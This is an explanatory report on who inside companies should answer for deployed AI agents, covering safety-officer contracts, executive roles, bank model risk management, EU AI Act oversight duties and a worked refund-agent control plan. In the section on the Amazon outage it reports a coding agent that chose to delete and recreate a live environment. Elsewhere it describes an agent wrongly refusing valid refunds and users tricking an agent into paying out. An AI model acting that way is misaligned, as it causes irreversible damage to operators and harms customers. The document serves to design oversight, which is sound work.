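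The EU code makes the heads of research and product responsible for the risk but gives the monitoring executive no firm protection. A developer could add that protection by contract. The contract could say that only independent directors may dismiss the head of safety, that nobody may dictate the content of a risk assessment, and that the company will pay the head's legal costs unless a court finds dishonesty. It could also require severance pay unless the company proves that the dismissal was unrelated to any objection the head had raised, borrowing California's rule on the burden of proof.

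Such a contract is stronger than a policy because the company can't rewrite it without the officer's agreement. But it ends when the officer leaves, and the company can then offer the next candidate a weaker one or leave the post empty. Only a legal duty to fill the post within a time limit, like Britain's 12 weeks, would prevent the company from leaving it empty.

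## Who should answer for AI behaviour in companies that deploy it

Most of the new AI laws bind the companies that train models, but far more companies use models than train them. A retailer, for example, might pay for access to a developer's model and build a customer service agent on it. The agent answers complaints and can issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval.

A retailer that deploys an AI agent to handle refunds has chosen that task, and could have limited the agent to questions about delivery times. The retailer sets the agent's permissions, so it can let the agent refund a card but not change a customer's address. It supplies the order records and refund policy, and writes the agent's instructions. It also decides who monitors the agent and which refunds need human approval.

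The retailer has no say in how the supplier trains the model. If the model tends to give in to people who insist, the retailer can instruct it not to but usually can't train the tendency away. The supplier may also switch to a new version that responds differently to the same instructions, and the retailer may notice only when refunds start to rise.

Permissions are therefore the retailer's most dependable control. If the payment system rejects any refund above $200, the limit holds however the model behaves, whereas a limit set only in the agent's instructions depends on the model following them.

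### What a contract can settle

Contracts divide some of the responsibility between supplier and customer. Under typical business terms, the supplier promises to keep the service running and protect the customer's data, while the customer promises to use the model lawfully and check its answers. Suppliers often limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid over the past year. Suppose a retailer pays $120,000 a year and its AI agent's mistakes cost it $900,000. Even if the supplier accepts all the blame, this limit would leave the retailer with $780,000 of the loss.

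The retailer would also want the supplier to keep the same model version for a stated period, give notice before changing it, preserve logs and help investigate incidents. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small shop usually has to accept the standard ones. Many deployers have no contract with the developer, because they buy their agent from a software company that built it on someone else's model. That company may not hear about a model change much sooner than its customers do.

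The law doesn't fill all these gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the ownership of AI systems as "ill-specified", leaving open whether the companies that develop or buy them should be accountable. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that turns a general tool into a high-risk system, for example by using it to screen job applicants, takes on the maker's duties. The original supplier must normally help by providing information. But Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes an exception for suppliers that have expressly ruled out such a change, so a clause in the supplier's terms can leave the deployer to meet those duties without that help.

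Insurance may not cover the difference either. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT. The report found that standard policies leave significant gaps and that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, presumably from a very low base.

### Which department has the job now

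Companies differ in which department they put in charge of AI. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026) cites figures showing that information security has primary responsibility for AI at 21% of organisations, data and analytics at 17%, and dedicated AI governance staff at 14%. Stanford and McKinsey surveyed nearly 500 respondents in December 2025 and January 2026 and found that technology, information security and compliance functions mainly ran AI governance, according to MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, adds that companies had been moving the job from data and analytics teams to dedicated governance staff. Stanford HAI reports that the number of such posts grew by 17% in 2025, and that the share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%.

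Lawyers and privacy staff look more important in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which reports that half of AI governance professionals work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. It was published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Credo AI, which sells governance software, and draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. A privacy association probably reaches more privacy staff than engineers, so the true share may be lower. Of the respondents, 64% said their AI governance budget was too small and 18% said it was sufficient.

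A company can name an owner for AI risk and still be unprepared for an incident. *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), by the audit firm Schellman, found that most enterprises had a sense of who owned AI risk but few knew what would happen in an incident. *From Code to Compensation* (2025), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that only about 4% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed that their board was involved in overseeing AI.

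Estimates of how many companies have a chief AI officer vary widely. The highest comes from the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The 2026 CEO study* (2026); People Matters' *76% of firms now have a Chief AI Officer* describes its sample. The lowest is in *The Chief AI Officer Era*, by the consultancy Avasant. Two other surveys fall in between, one by Amazon Web Services, reported in Fortune (2025), and one by the industry adviser Randy Bean, reported in JD Supra's *The State of AI*.

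| Source | Sponsor's business | Sample | Companies with a chief AI officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Institute for Business Value | Sells AI systems and advice | 2,000 chief executives | 76% in 2026, 26% in 2025 |
| Fortune, on Amazon's survey | Sells cloud computing and AI | 3,739 senior IT decision-makers | 60% in 2025 |
| JD Supra, on Bean's survey | Advises companies on data and AI | Nearly 110 large companies | 38.5%, up from 33.1% a year earlier, counting equivalent posts |
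| Avasant | Consultancy | Fortune 500 companies | Nearly one in four, counting only dedicated posts |

IBM and Amazon reported that 26% and 60% of organisations, respectively, had a chief AI officer in the same year, so much of the difference must come from whom they surveyed and how they defined the role. Bean's rise of about five percentage points in a year is more plausible than IBM's rise of fifty. The role is becoming more common, but probably only a minority of large companies have someone who does it full-time with no other duties.

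### Five candidates inside a deployer

The retailer's head of customer service is the business owner of the process. This person sees the complaints, knows what a fair refund looks like, and can hand the work back to human staff. But they also have a direct interest in keeping the agent, because it lowers the cost of each enquiry. Wrongly refusing a refund also improves the department's figures, at least until the customer complains.

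The chief information security officer (CISO) sees which systems the agent enters and can cut off its access within minutes. But security tools detect unusual access, and an agent that wrongly refuses a refund is using its access as the company intended. The CISO would also have to judge whether another department's decisions are fair. And a CISO who reports to the chief information officer (CIO) may struggle to question the CIO's projects.

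*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) predicts that if the CIO is the only owner, business managers will treat the controls as a form to fill in, technical teams will concentrate on whatever they can easily measure, and auditors will arrive after the important design choices have been made. These predictions are untested but plausible. The retailer's engineers, for example, could report that the agent was available 99.9% of the time without knowing how often it was right.

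A chief risk officer (CRO) can compare the agent's risks with the company's other risks and take a dispute to the board, but can stop the agent only if the company has granted a veto. The CRO gains little from the refund agent itself, so pressure to approve it is more likely to come from above. In BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey that included 640 chief executives, 72% of them said they were the main decision-maker on AI, and half believed their job depended on getting AI strategy right. A CRO who delays an agent at such a company may be holding up a project that matters to the chief executive.

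The general counsel or head of compliance knows the supplier's contract and reads letters from regulators. They can usually stop an agent from doing something unlawful. They have less authority over behaviour that is lawful but mistaken, such as wasting the company's money by giving $150 to anyone who complains twice. A general counsel who has to defend the company in court may also want fewer written records of its mistakes than an investigation needs.

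The chief AI officer has the best view of all the company's agents, their suppliers and planned changes to the models. This officer can often withdraw an agent from the company's shared software and may also control the agent's funding. State of AI's *The Chief AI Officer* cites a 2025 IBM finding that 61% of chief AI officers controlled their organisation's AI budget.

These officers can face a conflict of interest when they judge safety. IBM's *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value* explains that organisations created the post partly to "accelerate AI-related business outcomes". For example, an officer might be promised a $50,000 bonus for having 40 agents in use by December. If 38 are running in late November and the last two have failed a safety test, the officer could lose the bonus by deciding that the failures matter.

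The evidence that chief AI officers succeed mostly concerns adoption and profit. IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer* reports that companies with a chief AI officer earned a 5% higher return on their AI investments. Futurum Group (2026), an analyst firm, surveyed 820 decision-makers and found that a chief AI officer was the main decision-maker at 29.4% of the organisations with the most advanced use of AI, compared with 11.5% of the rest. Neither figure measures how often customers were harmed, and both differences may arise because companies that take AI seriously are more likely to create the post.

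*Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (2025) suggests that a chief AI officer could oversee strategy, compliance and risk management together. This would put all the relevant knowledge in one place, but the person who promotes an agent would also judge whether it is safe. Avasant reports that one in five firms appoints a separate leader for responsible AI alongside the chief AI officer, so that different people build and check the systems, though this does little if the responsible AI leader reports to the chief AI officer.

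In most deployers, the business owner of the process should answer for an AI agent's behaviour, and a chief risk officer or head of compliance should be able to refuse a launch. Holding the business owner responsible is fair because that person decided to use the agent and can change how the department works. The person who can refuse a launch must be someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the agent. The CISO can handle access, and the chief AI officer can supply the tools and deal with the developer, but neither has to answer for what the agent does, such as issuing refunds.

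*The Authority Resolution Framework* argues instead that business, technology and risk leaders should be jointly accountable. All three should help design the controls, but joint accountability dilutes responsibility, as Schuett warned AI developers. The three leaders can design an agent's limits together and still choose one of themselves to explain any failure to the board.

### Amazon's deleted environment

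In mid-December 2025, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change the system, and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon made Kiro but built it on Anthropic's models, which put Amazon in the position of a deployer.

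Amazon disputed the Financial Times's account of the cause. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured access role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. They said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. They also said the company had a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

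Amazon has a point, since wide permissions are dangerous whoever holds them. They are also something a deployer controls, so its explanation shifts the question from the model to the company. The engineer could blame the access role. Whoever managed access could say the roles were designed for people. The team behind Kiro could point out that the agent normally asks before acting, and the managers who set the target had only asked people to use it. The public accounts don't identify anyone whose job was to decide whether an agent needed the same second approval as a human.

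After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The outage was small, and the company said it received no customer enquiries about it. Much of the account of what happened inside Amazon comes from unnamed employees, but they and the company agree that an engineer's access was broader than it should have been.

### How banks check their models

Banks have a well-developed method, called model risk management, for controlling models that can be wrong. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the current American version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in April 2026. A model that predicts which credit card customers will fail to repay shows how the method works.

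The bank first enters the model in an inventory of every model it uses or is developing, with enough detail to understand the risks. It then names the people responsible for each stage, from development to monitoring. At many banks, the model's "owner" is the manager whose business relies on it, who in this case might be the head of card lending.

Before the bank uses the model, other experts validate it. They check whether the design makes sense, for example whether the data include a recession. They also compare predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3% of customers would default and 5% did, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. Monitoring continues as long as the bank uses the model, because customers and the economy change. If the bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it should restrict the model's use or watch it more closely.

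The guidance calls the most important part "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get things changed. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to make colleagues act. A validator's challenge isn't effective if they find the error in the default rate but can't persuade the head of card lending to stop using the model. Internal audit then checks whether the whole process works, generally without repeating the validation.

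A model from an outside supplier gets the same treatment, although the supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret. The bank can still test how the model performs and monitor the results. Almost every company that uses a large language model is in this position.

The new guidance nevertheless excludes generative and agentic AI, in a footnote that calls them "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for these systems under their existing risk management. CIMCON, a software vendor, reports in *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026) that the exclusion still stood in August and that examiners were already asking banks how they governed such systems. The OCC, which regulates national banks, promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

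Even for ordinary models, the guidance is not binding. It replaces guidance from 2011 and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It also says that good validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on where the validators sit in the organisation. This is a useful caution for companies changing their reporting lines, but validators' pay still needs the same protection as risk officers' pay.

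The method needs some changes to suit an agent. A credit model produces a number that a person or a rule acts on, whereas an agent acts by itself. The inventory should therefore list each agent's purpose, what it can do, and the current version of the supplier's model. The company also has to repeat its tests whenever that version changes, which may be several times a year.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

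Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems, such as those that assess applicants for credit or jobs, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. The companies must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

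The article leaves companies free to organise the oversight, so it doesn't specify which executive should answer for the system. Banks and other financial firms meet the monitoring duty by following their existing internal governance rules.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, including those for credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Transparency rules, including those on telling people they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

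An agent that refunds shoppers is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the retailer could ignore Article 26, but the article's test for an overseer is still worth using. A supervisor who can recognise the agent's mistakes but has to ask head office before pausing it has the competence that the test requires but not the authority.

### A refund of up to $200

Suppose the retailer's agent decides 1,000 refund requests a day and grants 600, averaging $50 each. The retailer is large enough to have all five candidates, and divides the work like this.

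| Job | Who does it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Answer for the agent | Head of customer service | Proposes the agent, signs the launch approval and explains any failure |
| Test it and refuse a launch if necessary | CRO | Uses testers who did not build the agent |
| Set the limits | Chief financial officer | $200 a refund and $45,000 a day, both enforced by the payment system |
| Watch it | Customer service supervisors | Review 50 randomly chosen decisions a day, including refusals |
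| Switch it off | The supervisor on duty or the CISO's on-call engineer | Either can act alone, without permission |
| Approve a restart | Head of customer service and CRO | Both must agree, after new tests |
| Report to the board | CRO | Every quarter, or immediately after serious harm |

The daily limit matters more than the limit on each refund. If a trick for fooling the agent spread online, 5,000 people might try it in one evening, and at $200 each they would cost the company $1 million. With the daily limit, the payment system stops the agent after $45,000. The company should also cap the total for each order, or a customer could collect $600 in three refunds.

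Before the launch, the CRO's testers hold 300 trial conversations with the agent. If it makes no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, provided the trials resemble real enquiries. At 1,000 decisions a day, an agent with an error rate just under 1% would still make nearly ten mistakes a day. The head of customer service has to decide whether that is acceptable, perhaps by comparing it with the human staff's record.

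Suppose the supplier changes the model, and the agent starts refusing valid claims from customers who write in poor English. Wrong decisions rise from 1% to 12%. A spending limit won't catch this because refunds fall, and the head of customer service may be pleased with the savings. But a daily random sample of 50 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least three mistakes. At the normal error rate, that would happen only about once in ten weeks. The company has told its supervisors to pause the agent whenever they find three mistakes in a sample, so the supervisor on duty pauses it.

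The 1,000 daily requests then go to human staff. If the retailer has dismissed most of those staff, the queue will grow quickly and supervisors will become reluctant to pause the agent again, so the retailer has to budget for some spare staff. The chief AI officer asks the supplier what changed, the CISO's team preserves the logs, and the CRO's testers repeat the trials with more examples of poor English. The head of customer service finds the customers who were wrongly turned away and pays them.

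The CRO's quarterly report to the directors should cover how many agents the company runs, what the most powerful ones can do, how often staff paused them and which tests the agents failed. It should also list any launch that went ahead over the CRO's objection. It need not cover individual refunds.

### The same agent at a firm of 50 people

A retailer with 50 employees probably has no CRO, CISO, general counsel or chief AI officer. Small companies tend to give responsibility for AI behaviour to whoever runs the company. In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, companies with revenue below $100 million made up 20% of the sample but 37% of the companies whose most senior AI governance employee reported to the chief executive.

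The chief executive should answer for the agent, since nobody else can settle a dispute about it. But the chief executive probably wanted the agent, so someone else has to check it. The finance manager is a good choice, provided their pay doesn't depend on how much the agent saves. The operations manager can run the agent day to day while the finance manager controls the limits in the payment system, and either of them can switch it off.

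Some of the work is easier at a smaller scale. If the agent decides 20 requests a day, the finance manager can read every decision the next morning, and a daily limit of $1,000 is enough. The inventory fits on one page. The firm can pay an outside specialist for a day of testing before the launch and again after a major change of model. It is unlikely to be able to negotiate the contract, so it should choose a supplier that lets customers stay on a fixed version, and keep its backups where the agent can't reach them.

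The finance manager also needs someone to call if the chief executive ignores a warning, such as an outside director, an investor or the firm's accountant. Such a contact gives less protection than a board committee, because the chief executive may own the company and can dismiss the finance manager the same day.

If nobody at the firm has the time or knowledge to check the agent, a person should approve each refund before it goes out and review each refusal. At a minute each, 20 decisions a day take 20 minutes.
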